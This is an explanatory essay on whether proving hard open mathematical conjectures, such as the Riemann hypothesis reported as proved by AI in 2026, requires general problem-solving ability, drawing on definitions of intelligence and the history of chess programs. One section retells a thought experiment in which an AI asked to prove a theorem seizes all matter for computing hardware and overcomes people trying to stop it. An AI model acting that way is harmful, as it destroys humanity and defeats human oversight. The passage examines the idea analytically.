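# Whether solving hard open mathematical problems requires general problem-solving ability

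## The claim that hard mathematics needs general ability, and the reply

The generality claim is that any system able to solve hard open problems in mathematics must have general problem-solving ability, meaning the ability to reach goals across many different domains, including unfamiliar ones. The narrow reply is that competence limited to mathematics could be enough, as competence limited to chess was enough to beat every human player. For decades, people on both sides argued mostly from analogy. In 2026, AI solved several famous open problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. These results are evidence on the question, but people disagree about what they support.

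### Problems, proofs and machines

An open problem is a precisely stated mathematical question that nobody had answered when the system attempted it. The setter of a competition problem already has the answer, and contestants know that a solution exists and that it fits in the time allowed. The mathematician Daniel Litt, interviewed in Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, points out that the best students have about an hour and a half for a problem at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which limits how hard it can be. An open conjecture may be false, and the tools needed to settle it may not exist yet.

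The generality claim is about hard open problems, the ones that capable mathematicians have seriously worked on without success. Some very hard problems are not open, because somebody already knows the answer. By the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, AI systems were solving problems of this kind that were meant to be manageable only for top experts. Other problems are open but not very hard, because few people tried them or because everyone who did missed the same trick. In the spring of 2026, an amateur with a subscription to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro solved one of the many questions left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Kucharski, in *Solving maths won't solve intelligence*, repeats the mathematician Terence Tao's diagnosis that the people who had looked at the problem had all gone slightly wrong at the first move.

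A formal proof is written in a language exact enough for a computer to check every step. Lean is the most widely used program for writing and checking such proofs, and mathlib is its shared library of proved mathematics. A valid proof of the wrong statement is worthless, so somebody must also confirm that the theorem in the file is the one intended, as Yates (2026) warned in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* on the day of the Riemann announcement. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how the Lean and Mathlib communities checked both the statement and the proof. They used two independent tools to compare the final theorem with the statement of the hypothesis that experts had already vetted for mathlib, and they ran the proof through several checkers written in different programming languages.

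None of this required anyone to understand the argument. Alpöge, an Anthropic mathematician, found the proof with the company's model Claude and released it before mastering much of the surrounding mathematics (Alpöge 2026). Formal proof is the clearest case of a checkable task, one whose answer people can test reliably and with little effort.

Several kinds of program attempt such tasks. A SAT solver decides whether any assignment of true or false to a formula's variables makes the whole formula true. Mathematicians can translate some finite questions into such formulas. A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring its attempts and adjusting it so that attempts like the good ones become more likely. In mathematics, a proof checker can supply the score.

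A specialised prover is a system built or trained only to prove mathematical statements. A general-purpose model is a large language model trained for many kinds of work, including mathematics. Researchers sometimes use "general-purpose" more broadly. The survey *AI for Mathematics* (2026) applies it even to language models trained only on mathematics, because they serve many areas of the subject. Those models don't count as general-purpose here, because the generality claim is about ability beyond mathematics.

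### The argument in premises

The generality claim is the conclusion of a short argument:

1. Hard open problems take open-ended search, invented abstractions and long-range planning.
2. A system with these abilities in mathematics has them, or readily gains them, in any domain.
3. So a system that solves such problems is a general problem solver.

The case for premise 1 starts with the size of the search space. If a prover can choose among *b* moves at each step, there are *b*ⁿ possible sequences of *n* steps. With ten moves and a proof of twenty steps, that is 10²⁰ sequences, and ten times the hardware lets a blind search go just one step deeper. A prover can learn from experience which moves tend to work. *LEMMA* (2022), a paper on a system that learns abstractions while it learns to search, argues that this helps only up to a point, because the number of sequences still grows exponentially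 with the length of the solution.

People cope by inventing abstractions, which package a pattern of reasoning as a single reusable move. A good definition does this, and so does a lemma, an intermediate statement proved once and then used in larger proofs. Suppose the prover in the example gains ten new moves that suit the proof, each doing the work of five old ones. The proof now takes four steps from a menu of twenty moves, so there are 20⁴, or 160,000, sequences to try. But someone or something first has to find those ten moves among the many useless ones.

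Hard problems take planning, because people don't solve them by listing possible moves. Students who get stuck set themselves sub-goals, look up definitions and try examples. *AI for Mathematics* (2023), a cognitive science essay with the same short title as the survey, treats such planning as crucial to mathematical reasoning, and adds that mathematicians also invent new goals, problems and concepts. Tao made a similar point about the Riemann hypothesis. In a March 2026 interview quoted in Williams's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026), he said mathematicians prize such problems partly because they are fairly sure that a proof needs a new type of mathematics, or a connection between areas that nobody had linked.

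*Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (April 2026) outlines a discovery system that combines these abilities. The system picks a theorem to prove, tries for a limited time, learns from the result, decides what to keep, and starts again. If a piece of proof keeps recurring, the system can turn it into an abstraction. The search for proofs resembles game playing and can use methods that already work for games. How to reward a system for creating abstractions, or for exploring, was still an open question when the paper appeared. If premise 1 is right, hard open problems depend on the abilities that researchers knew least about training directly.

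Premise 2 has two versions, and the evidence for them differs. On the stronger version, a system that can search, abstract and plan in mathematics can already do so elsewhere. The usual evidence for this comes from humans. In *The Role of General Intelligence in Mathematical Reasoning*, Keren (2021) holds that people's mathematical reasoning must ultimately rest on their general intelligence, and sets out a framework in which a learner represents mathematical objects on a par with other objects. That may well be true of people, who evolved with one brain for everything, but a machine need not prove theorems the same way.

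On the weaker version, the system lacks the other abilities but can readily acquire them. According to the reading-group summary *Superintelligence 8*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom allowed for this in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), where he suggested that an AI with strong skills in AI research might build its own social skills. Extending this to mathematics requires an argument that mathematical ability can lead to ability in AI research. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, offered one after the Riemann proof. In a post reproduced in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Zvi, 2026), he wrote that the methods should generalise to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", and that making AI better at making AI falls in that category.

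This claim is narrower than premise 2 because it concerns the methods that produced the system, which developers could apply again to other work, and covers only checkable tasks. It could still be enough to support Yudkowsky's worry if improving AI is checkable and a better AI can then learn the other tasks.

Wei, a researcher at OpenAI, told Scientific American that the company used general-purpose methods on olympiad problems, hoping they would also work outside mathematics. Bubeck and Ryu, also of OpenAI, describe their training methods as general too, according to Developments Today's *Math is becoming the proving ground for advanced AI*. But OpenAI chose to use general methods, so its results can show only that such methods are enough for mathematics, not that mathematics requires them.

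The argument also depends on an unstated assumption that search, abstraction and planning are most of what solving problems takes. Without it, the conclusion doesn't follow even if those skills carry over to every domain. Kucharski doubts the assumption because many of the decisions people face have no provable answer. One of Kucharski's examples is the Prussian legal code of 1794, whose drafters tried to cover every possible situation in more than 17,000 articles. They left technical terms undefined and many cases unanswered, so judges had to fall back on their own interpretation. A defender of the claim can reply that general problem-solving ability is only about reaching goals, not choosing them. That seems right, but the distinction helps less when the goal is a fair verdict, because half the difficulty is working out what would count as one.

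The generality claim covers any system, so a single program that solved hard open problems and could do nothing else would refute it. Establishing the claim is harder. A general-purpose model that solves such a problem supports it much less than it might seem to, because the model may have used only a small part of its abilities.

### Where the narrow reply can attack

Someone who gives the narrow reply can deny premise 1 by arguing that a system that has absorbed more of the literature than any person could, and that tries combinations of known techniques very fast, may reach results that people could reach only by invention. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, written before the results of autumn 2026, gives this some support. It reports that even the most impressive AI contributions up to then had consisted of applying known techniques. It adds that nobody can know which of Epoch AI's open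 problems need new theory until the finished solutions have been studied. This is a problem for premise 1, because any claim that an unsolved problem *requires* invention is a guess about a proof that nobody has seen. Tao's expectation about the Riemann hypothesis was an informed guess of this kind.

The other option is to grant premise 1 and deny premise 2. On this view, the system does search, abstract and plan, but only in a subject with fixed rules and a reliable check on every step. Williams describes how this might look, with AI models that solve the hardest mathematical problems but struggle to plan a wedding. Snider (2026), in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, thinks events have gone roughly this way, with superhuman research arriving before broad real-world autonomy even though the laboratories train their models for both. A commenter asked Snider how the two differ, and whether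 research failed to count as autonomy only because it didn't involve a robot. The question is fair, because weeks of unsupervised work on a computer already look like a kind of autonomy. Whether such work counts as general ability depends on what "general" means.

A critic can also deny both premises. The comparison with chess suggests this, because a chess engine does not think as a grandmaster does and can only play chess. Denying either premise is enough to block the argument, but the practical implications differ. If premise 1 is false, a machine could solve famous problems without having any powerful planning or abstraction to apply elsewhere. If only premise 2 is false, the machine has those abilities but can use them only in mathematics, perhaps just because of what its developers trained it on. More training might then remove the limit.

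### The machine that only wanted a proof

If the generality claim is true, we could not count on an AI confined to mathematics being harmless because it can do nothing else. Its harmlessness would have to depend on its goals or on what its operators let it access. An AI's abilities don't necessarily determine its goals. The psychologist Steven Pinker insists that "being smart is not the same as wanting something" in a passage quoted in *Superintelligence 12*, another of the reading-group summaries.

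In an old thought experiment, someone asks an AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The AI works out that more computing power would help, so it turns all the matter in the solar system into computing hardware, exterminating humanity in the process. The LessWrong wiki entry *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* tentatively credits the idea to Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) describes it in nearly these words, and Bostrom retold it in *Superintelligence* as a case of "infrastructure profusion", in which an AI pursuing some goal diverts most resources into infrastructure at people's expense. A mathematical goal suits the story because it is entirely a matter of computation, as Fox observes in *Computronium*, so the AI has no use for the planets except as hardware.

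The thought experiment is about goals, and shows how a harmless-sounding request could lead to catastrophe if the machine cares about nothing else. To take apart a planet, the AI would need more than the ability to prove theorems. It would also need to do engineering, carry out a long campaign in the physical world, and get past the people trying to stop it. The summary of Bostrom's chapter states that failures of this sort suppose that somebody has already built an unprecedentedly competent agent. Yudkowsky made the same assumption in 2001 and even drew some comfort from it. He reasoned that an AI intelligent enough to convert the solar system would be intelligent enough to notice that doing so was not friendly, provided that it was working for people's benefit in the first place. The thought experiment is therefore not evidence that hard mathematics needs general ability, because it assumes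 that the machine had that ability before it was given the mathematical problem.

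## What general problem-solving ability means

People who argue about the generality claim don't always mean the same ability. Some mean doing well across many domains, and some mean learning new skills quickly. Others mean being able to search for a way to reach any goal, or whatever makes people who do well on one test tend to do well on others. A system can have one of these abilities without the rest, so the claim could be true of one and false of another.

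### Breadth of performance

On the most natural reading, a system has general ability if it can do many different things. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, gathered experts' informal definitions of intelligence and condensed them into one, "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned it into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E

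- π is the agent, meaning any rule for choosing the next action given everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, a rule that answers each action with an observation and a reward. The rewards define the goal, so a chess environment might pay out only for checkmate.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in μ.
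- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that specifies μ.
- Υ(π) is the agent's overall score.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight, halving the weight for each extra bit needed to specify the environment. One that takes 20 bits counts 1/1,024 as much as one that takes 10.

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, scores very badly on this measure because chess has little weight and Deep Blue can do nothing else. Legg and Hutter argue that a crude program would score higher just by keeping a table of which actions have brought rewards after which observations, because it could exploit simple patterns almost anywhere. They point out that Kasparov would still be a formidable player if the rules of chess changed, whereas Deep Blue would be useless until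 engineers reworked it.

The formula also gives mathematics very little weight. An environment that rewards proofs of the Riemann hypothesis has to include a statement of the hypothesis and a way of checking proofs, so it takes much longer to specify than a simple guessing game. Proving the hypothesis would therefore add almost nothing to a machine's score. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects more generally that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, but an agent's score depends almost completely on those at or below 100. It also objects that the score varies with the reference machine, which is in effect the programming language used to measure program length. And nobody can compute K exactly, so nobody can compute Υ. Legg and Hutter accept this and say they were offering a definition, not a practical test.

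Someone worried about what a theorem-proving machine might do would choose different weights anyway, giving a lot of weight to engineering, persuasion and computer security however many bits it took to describe them. The idea of breadth still makes sense with these weights, but it then depends on a list of domains and a standard for each, and a system can have more or less of it.

### Efficiency in learning new skills

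A system may do well in many domains only because its developers gave it a huge amount of knowledge or practice in each. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, says that developers can "buy" skill in this way. Chollet gives the example of a program that stores video game situations with the right action for each, and responds to a new situation with the action stored for the most similar one. With unlimited examples, the program could master any video game, but it would be no better at learning than it was at the start.

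Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over some scope of tasks. Roughly, each task contributes

value of the task × skill reached × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

The full formula also weights each possible course of training by its probability, counts only those that bring the system to the required skill, and averages the result over all the tasks in the scope.

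Chollet measures the last three quantities against the length of the shortest program that does the task well enough. *Priors* are the share of that program that the system in effect contains before training. *Experience* is the relevant new information the system receives during training. *Generalisation difficulty* is the share of the program still missing given both the untrained system and the simplest program that performs perfectly on the training examples. If that simplest program already does the real task well enough, the difficulty is zero and the system earns no credit.

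Suppose two systems reach the same skill on the same task, with equal generalisation difficulty and priors of 0.1 each, but one needs 0.1 of experience and the other needs 0.7. The formula divides by 0.2 for the quick learner and by 0.8 for the slow one, so the quick learner gets four times the credit, even though both would score the same on a test of their final skill.

A system can't solve an open problem by recalling a stored answer, because no one has found the answer yet. But it might still owe its success to practice on a vast number of other theorems. In Chollet's view, skill at a task never demonstrates intelligence unless the task is itself to acquire skills across a broad range of tasks. Someone who thinks hard open problems require general ability could answer that research mathematics is such a task, because the solver has to learn or invent techniques along the way.

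This answer has some merit, but all those techniques are mathematical. Chollet distinguishes *broad* generalisation, coping with unforeseen situations within one category of related tasks, from *extreme* generalisation, coping with new tasks that share only abstract features with familiar ones. A machine that had worked only on geometry and then taught itself number theory would show broad generalisation, but the generality claim requires something closer to extreme generalisation.

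*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) grants that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that it is all of intelligence. Chollet also devised a benchmark, ARC, of abstract puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard to solve by memory or brute force. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that a definition tied so closely to one class of puzzle may end up measuring aptitude at those puzzles. Chollet himself doesn't claim that his definition is the only correct one. The generality claim hardly depends on whether efficient learning deserves the name "intelligence", because a system that could learn anything from a little exposure would not stay narrow for long once it had that exposure.

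### Search that accepts any goal

In 1957 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon created the General Problem Solver (GPS), a program they described in *Computers and Automation* (1959). GPS represents a problem as *objects* and *operators* that turn one object into another. In chess, the objects are positions and the operators are legal moves. In a formal proof, the objects are axioms and theorems and the operators are rules of inference.

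The main method of the General Problem Solver (GPS) is means-ends analysis, which uses three types of goal: turn object *a* into object *b*, reduce a particular difference between them, and apply a particular operator. GPS compares the current object with the goal object, picks a difference, and looks for an operator that reduces differences of that type. If the operator can't yet be applied to the object, GPS adds the goal of changing the object so that it can, and repeats the process. Newell, Shaw and Simon give the example of a parent who wants to take a child to nursery school. The difference is distance. A car reduces distance, but the parent's car needs a new battery. A repair shop has batteries but has to be told that the parent needs one, so the next step is to telephone.

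In logic, GPS might have to turn "R, and if not-P then Q" into "Q or P, and R". The two halves are in the wrong order, so it swaps them. One half still reads "if not-P then Q" where it should read "Q or P". GPS applies a rule for replacing "if" with "or", which gives "P or Q", and then swaps P and Q. It has twelve rules for logic, and at each step it uses the difference between the current expression and the target to choose which ones to try.

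Newell, Shaw and Simon called their General Problem Solver (GPS) general because they had separated its problem-solving methods from its subject matter. Somebody still had to supply the rules of each subject. Newell (1963) reports in *A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2* that the common core took about 4,700 words of computer memory. Symbolic logic took another 2,100, and "missionaries and cannibals", a puzzle about ferrying people across a river, took 900. This version fully covered only those two subjects, and Newell described handling a wide range of tasks as an aspiration. In practice, GPS could solve only simple problems that somebody had completely formalised, because larger problems had too many possible steps for it to search.

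A more recent definition doesn't use objects and operators. In *What's General-Purpose Search*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth (johnswentworth, 2022) calls a search process general-purpose if it takes a problem or goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that solves the problem or does well on the goal. Such a process is *retargetable*, meaning that a user can give it a different goal. It can also give itself goals. A route planner looking for a way from Los Angeles to Seattle can use the same procedure to get from Los Angeles to Sacramento, and a prover that needs a lemma can treat it as a new statement to prove.

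To search efficiently, a system needs heuristics, or rules of thumb about where to look. Wentworth argues that these tend to depend more on the environment than on the goal. For a busy person, it helps to find a free slot in the calendar first, whether the plan is to buy groceries, exercise or see a film. This is a problem for premise 2, that abilities shown in mathematics carry over to other domains. A sense of which lemmas are worth trying could help a prover with thousands of theorems but be useless for running a shop.

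But Wentworth also describes a way to produce new heuristics in any environment. One can ignore most of the constraints, solve the easier problem that results, and use its solution as a guide to the full problem. In a maze, for example, one can ignore the walls and then explore first in the directions that lead straight towards the exit. A prover that had learned this general method, and not only a stock of mathematical heuristics, would have a skill it could use outside mathematics.

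Wentworth says that search is only part of general problem solving. It also requires gathering information, building and updating a model of the situation, carrying out a plan, and noticing when the plan needs to change. A prover can do without much of this, because the axioms and the statement don't change while it works, and it carries out its plan just by writing down the proof.

It is also unclear how much should count as search. Oliver Sourbut, commenting on the post, objects that the definition seems to include matrix inversion, a fixed calculation that finds the best fit to any data of the right form. Sourbut would keep the word for processes that weigh up proposals. *Searching for Search* goes further, saying that people don't really know what search is outside a few clear examples. This makes it hard to look inside a neural network and tell whether it is searching. Retargetability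 is easier to test, because one can give the network new goals and see what it does.

### A common factor behind test scores

Early in the twentieth century the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people's results on seemingly unrelated intelligence tests were correlated, and proposed that a single factor, *g*, lay behind them all. In the simplest version of the model, a person's standardised score on a test is

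score = λ × *g* + *s*

where λ, the loading, is how strongly that test depends on *g*, and *s* is everything peculiar to the test. If the peculiar parts are unrelated to *g* and to each other, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Tests with loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 would have a correlation of 0.56.

Statisticians extract a common factor from the scores of many test-takers, so they can't find one in a single machine's scores, though they can rank the machine against others that took the same tests. The factor is only a tendency across a population, so individual exceptions don't refute it.

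Chollet compares *g* with physical fitness. People who run well also tend to swim well, and a varied set of athletic tests would produce a general factor of fitness. But that factor wouldn't imply that a very fit person can handle every physical task, such as surviving on the surface of Venus. Athletic tests cover only what human bodies can do, just as intelligence tests cover only what human minds can do.

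If AI systems that were better at mathematics also tended to be better at other things, it would be reasonable to expect the next strong mathematical system to be good at other things too. That expectation would be weaker for a system built in an unusual way. Even a very strong correlation would not show that a machine *must* have the other abilities to do mathematics.

### The learning method and the system it produces

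AlphaZero, from Google DeepMind, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. The same learning algorithm produced a separate player for each game, and the chess player can't play Go. Whether AlphaZero is general therefore depends on whether the name refers to the algorithm or to one of the players.

Chollet's theory distinguishes an "intelligent system", which does the learning, from the "skill program" it produces, a frozen set of abilities for one task. Chollet thinks people confuse the two because they occur together in humans. Nobody is born knowing chess, so anyone who plays it well must have been able to learn it, and could presumably have learned many other things instead. With a chess program, the general ability may have belonged entirely to the programmers.

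The same could be true of mathematics. A general method might produce a prover that can only prove theorems. That prover could be harmless even if the method is dangerous, because someone could use the method to train a system that breaks into computers. If the prover solved hard open problems, it would refute the generality claim but not Yudkowsky's argument, which was about the methods behind the Riemann proof.

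The distinction is less clear for a system that keeps learning while it works. If a prover retrains itself after every failed attempt, the training method is part of the running system. One would then have to ask what the system can do now, what else it could learn, and from what material.

### Three strengths of "requires"

How strong the claim that hard mathematics requires general ability is depends on what "requires" means. In its strongest form, the claim is that general ability is *logically necessary*, so that no possible system could solve hard open problems without it, however much time and memory the system had. This is false for any problem whose answer has a formal proof, because a program that lists every candidate proof in order of length and checks each one will eventually find a correct one. The program may need far more computing power than anyone will ever have, but it is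 still logically possible.

A weaker version is that general ability is *necessary with feasible computing power*, meaning that nothing people could actually build and run would solve hard open problems without it. The generality claim depends on this version. To exclude cheating and luck, the claim should be about systems that can solve such problems repeatedly without being told how. Otherwise, a program might count because somebody had given it the key idea, or because it had stumbled on a single proof. Even then, the claim is hard to establish, because one would have to rule out every narrow method that nobody has thought of yet. It may also stop being true as computers improve, if some narrow method needs too much computing power today but not in ten years.

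The weakest version is only that general ability was *the route that developers took*. That could be true just because a company found it cheaper to train one model for everything than to train a separate one for mathematics. Knowing this helps predict what the next few successful systems will be like. But people who hope for a safe AI confined to mathematics want to know whether somebody could build one on purpose, and this version doesn't settle that.

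### Four hard cases

In these four cases, whether the problem-solver counts as general depends on the sense of "general". Only the second case is real, although the others resemble real provers and mathematicians.

| | Breadth | Efficient learning | Search for any goal | Common factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A program that lists all proofs in order of length | No | No, it never learns | For any formal statement, but at hopeless cost | It would fail any timed test |
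| AlphaZero | No, each player knows one game | Poor, since it needs an enormous amount of practice | Only for ways to win the game it was trained on | One excellent score, and no others to compare |
| A gifted mathematician helpless in daily life | Narrow for a person, wide for a machine | Probably high | Yes | Probably high |
| A prover trained only on formal mathematics | No, only mathematics | Unknown outside mathematics | For any formal statement | It could not take most of the tests |

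The program that lists proofs arguably fits Wentworth's definition, because it accepts any statement as a goal and returns a proof if there is one. But few people would call it a general problem solver. The natural way to exclude it is to count a search as general-purpose only if it finds its plans with a feasible amount of computation.

Whether a mathematician's helplessness in everyday life shows a lack of general ability depends on its cause. Someone who has never bothered to learn how to cook or pay a bill may be perfectly able to learn, while someone who has tried hard for years and still can't do it has a real gap in what they can learn. Either way, this person can presumably hold a conversation, recognise a friend and walk through a crowded station. Even the most unworldly mathematicians therefore have far broader abilities than a chess engine, although people sometimes cite them as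 evidence that mathematical talent can exist by itself.

The prover is the hardest case for the generality claim. Suppose it has seen only formal statements and proofs, never a description of a person, a building or a sum of money, and can still solve hard open problems with feasible resources. Then the claim is false if "general" means covering many subjects. It could still be true if "general" means being able to search for a way to reach any given goal, because the prover takes any mathematical statement as a goal and finds a proof by searching, and perhaps nothing without such a search could have done as well. But its goals would be limited to formal statements, so a user could not tell it that they wanted a bridge.

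We wouldn't know whether the claim held for efficient learning until somebody gave the prover a subject other than mathematics to learn. If it had succeeded through a great store of mathematical technique, it would start almost from nothing on the new subject, but if it had become good at working out the rules of unfamiliar systems, it might learn quickly. Its proofs alone might not show which explanation was right, and the difference matters a great deal to anyone deciding whether to connect the prover to the internet.

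## Chess and earlier predictions that a task would need general intelligence

People once predicted that playing chess well would require general intelligence, and by 1997 they had been proved wrong. In *Chess-Playing Programs and the Problem of Complexity* (1958), Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote that whoever devised a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual activity. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted more definitely in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) that no program that only played chess would ever beat everyone. He thought any program that did would have general intelligence, and might turn down a game because it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry.

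One reason to expect this was the size of the game. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Claude Shannon (1950) estimated that chess has about 10¹²⁰ possible lines of play, far too many for any machine to examine. Good human players consider only a few lines and use their understanding of the position to choose them, so it seemed that a machine would need similar understanding. The case for premise 1 is also an argument from the size of the search to the need for abstraction. Hofstadter had another reason, which was that he thought real intelligence depends on the ability to step outside a system and view it as a whole, and that nobody could confine a program with this ability to chess.

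In February 1996, after Deep Blue won the opening game of its first match against Kasparov, Hofstadter told a reporter that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it didn't. He said that Kasparov was still a deep thinker, but that a machine could play chess without deep thinking, much as an aeroplane flies without flapping its wings. In a 2023 interview excerpted in *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, he listed Kasparov's defeat among the events that had undermined his core beliefs, along with computer successes in Go, translation and poetry. He had once expected machines to take hundreds of years to get anywhere near the human mind.

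### How Deep Blue chose a move

Explicit rules are enough to play a few simple endgames. Shannon mentions a machine that Torres y Quevedo built in 1914, which could force checkmate with a king and rook against a lone king. Nobody has found such rules for the whole game, so chess programs look ahead.

The program generates every legal move from the current position, then every reply to each of those moves, and so on, which produces a branching *game tree*. If each position has 35 legal moves, looking eight moves ahead, four for each side, leads to 35⁸ or about 2.25 trillion final positions. Most of these are nowhere near the end of the game, so the program has to estimate how good they are. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe how engines of Deep Blue's type do this:

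score = *w*₁ × *f*₁ + *w*₂ × *f*₂ + …

Each *f* is a feature that people have chosen, such as material balance, pawn structure or king safety, and each *w* is a weight for how much that feature matters. The estimate is unreliable during an exchange of pieces, so the program plays out any captures before making it.

It then works backwards from these scores, assuming that each side will choose the move that is best for itself. Suppose the program has found that move B leads to a score of 0 if the opponent replies as well as possible. It then looks at move A and finds a reply that leads to −1. Move A can't be worth more than −1, so B is better, and the program can skip the other replies to A. This shortcut is called alpha-beta pruning. If the program happens to examine the best moves first, it needs to look at only about 3 million of the 2.25 trillion positions.

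IBM put Deep Blue's speed at about 200 million positions a second. At that rate, searching the full tree would take about three hours, and searching the pruned one about a sixtieth of a second. Pruning is less efficient in practice, but it still left Deep Blue time to look much further ahead.

The argument from the size of the game overlooked that a machine could look a moderate distance ahead, very fast, and make a crude estimate at the end. It didn't have to examine every line of play or understand chess as a grandmaster does. Ernest Davis writes in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, written between Deep Blue's two matches with Kasparov, that the program could do little else. It couldn't answer the question "What is checkmate?" or work out whether a bishop on a black square could ever reach a white one.

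### How AlphaZero learned to play

AlphaZero examines far fewer positions and evaluates them much better. Its neural network takes a position *s* and returns two things:

(*p*, *v*) = *f*(*s*)

Here *p* is a list of probabilities, one for each move, and *v* is an estimate of the final result, where a win is 1, a draw is 0 and a loss is −1. To choose a move, AlphaZero does the following:

1. It follows a line of play from the current position, favouring moves that the network rates as probable, that have led to good positions so far, and that it has not tried often.
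2. When it reaches a position it has not yet evaluated, it uses the network to evaluate it, and updates the average value of every move on the way there.
3. After repeating this many times, it plays a move that it has tried often, usually the one it has tried most.

The network starts with random settings, so its first games are close to random too. AlphaZero plays both sides. Each finished game supplies the actual result, *z*, and a record for every position of the share of tries that the search gave to each move, π. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

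(*z* − *v*)² − Σ π(*a*) log *p*(*a*), summed over the moves *a*

along with a small penalty that discourages extreme settings. The first part is smallest when the network predicts the result correctly, and the rest is smallest when its probabilities match the choices made by the search. The search usually finds better moves than the network would alone, so copying the search improves the network. The next search then starts from better probabilities.

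Silver and colleagues used 5,000 specialised processors to generate practice games, and AlphaZero overtook the champion chess engine Stockfish after four hours of training. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, the fully trained version won 28 games and drew 72. It examined 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined 70 million.

Neither Deep Blue nor AlphaZero could apply its chess skill to other tasks. Deep Blue's method of looking ahead works in other two-player games, but its features describe chess pieces, so people would have had to write new ones for each game. AlphaZero's chess network accepts only an encoded chessboard and returns only chess moves and a value for the position.

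The learning algorithm can be used for more tasks than the players it produces, but it requires an exact simulation of the task and a rule that determines the result. A program could not learn to run a shop this way, for example, because it would have no exact simulation of the town in which to practice millions of times.

### How far proving theorems resembles chess

Formal mathematics has fixed rules of inference. Lean can calculate exactly what remains to be proved after each step, just as a chess program can calculate the position after each move, and it can check whether the finished proof is valid. A prover can therefore practise as much as its developers can afford, without any contact with the outside world. This is the best reason to think that mathematics could be as separate from general ability as chess was.

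A chess player has only a few dozen legal moves to choose from, while someone writing a proof can introduce any term, definition or lemma at almost any point. The AI pioneer John McCarthy, quoted in Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon*, said that chess programs "rely on the limited effective branching of the chess move tree". AlphaZero's network has one output for each possible move, so it could not represent an unlimited choice. A language model can, because it writes each step one piece at a time from a fixed vocabulary. It can therefore write down any lemma, but it needs some other way to work out which lemmas would help.

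This difference matters because premise 1 includes inventing useful abstractions, which chess barely tested. Scientific American's *Is AI solving proofs—or just dividing our opinions?* (2026) reports a related point from the mathematician Mohammed Abouzaid, that mathematicians often prove something by inventing a concept that is easier to work with, whereas the AI models of early 2026 tended to combine existing tools in new ways. Deep Blue showed that a machine can manage without human abstractions when it has about 35 moves to choose from, but that is little evidence about a task where nobody can list the moves.

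Chess also supplies an opponent, which in self-play is always exactly as good as the player, so even a beginner wins about half of the games that aren't drawn and learns something from the results. A prover working on an open problem may have only failures to learn from. If each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of success, a thousand attempts give it only about a one-in-a-thousand chance of succeeding even once. The standard for success is also lower in chess, because a player can win by making fewer mistakes than the opponent, while a proof can't have any gaps.

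The lack of an opponent mainly makes training harder. Developers can try to replace the opponent with many theorems, from easy to very hard. They might not find enough theorems that are almost as hard as the open problems they care about, but that would not show that a prover needed general ability to make up for the shortage.

Proofs can also be of any length. The rules of chess eventually end every game, but no program can calculate, for every provable statement, a limit on the length of its shortest proof. With such a limit, one could decide whether any statement was provable by checking every possible proof up to that length, and Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide this in general. Claude's explanation of the Riemann proof runs to more than 250,000 pages, according to Olle Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*

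The length of proofs, taken alone, weakens the analogy with chess the least. AlphaZero rarely searches to the end of a game, and a prover could also estimate how promising an unfinished proof was. Length matters more when combined with the unlimited choice of steps, because people keep long proofs manageable by finding good lemmas.

Chess shows that a machine doesn't necessarily need general intelligence for a task just because people use theirs for it. It is much weaker evidence that a narrow machine could solve hard open mathematical problems.

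### Forecasts about mathematics

In a 1958 paper quoted in *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, Simon and Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it, and a computer would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem". The chess prediction came true 29 years late. No computer had found an important new theorem by 1968, and the date for the mathematics prediction depends on how important the theorem has to be and how much people may help. According to *The Logic Theorist and its children*, Simon and Newell also predicted in the 1958 paper that within "a visible future" machines would be able to handle the whole range of problems to which people had applied their minds.

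More recent surveys asked AI researchers when machines would have an even chance of reaching various milestones. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) covers 352 researchers who answered in 2016, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) covers 2,778 who answered in 2023.

| Milestone | 2016 survey | 2023 survey |
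|---|---|---|
| Routinely prove theorems that top journals would publish | 2059 | 2045 |
| Solve a long-standing problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | Not asked | 2050 |
| Do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2061 | 2047 |

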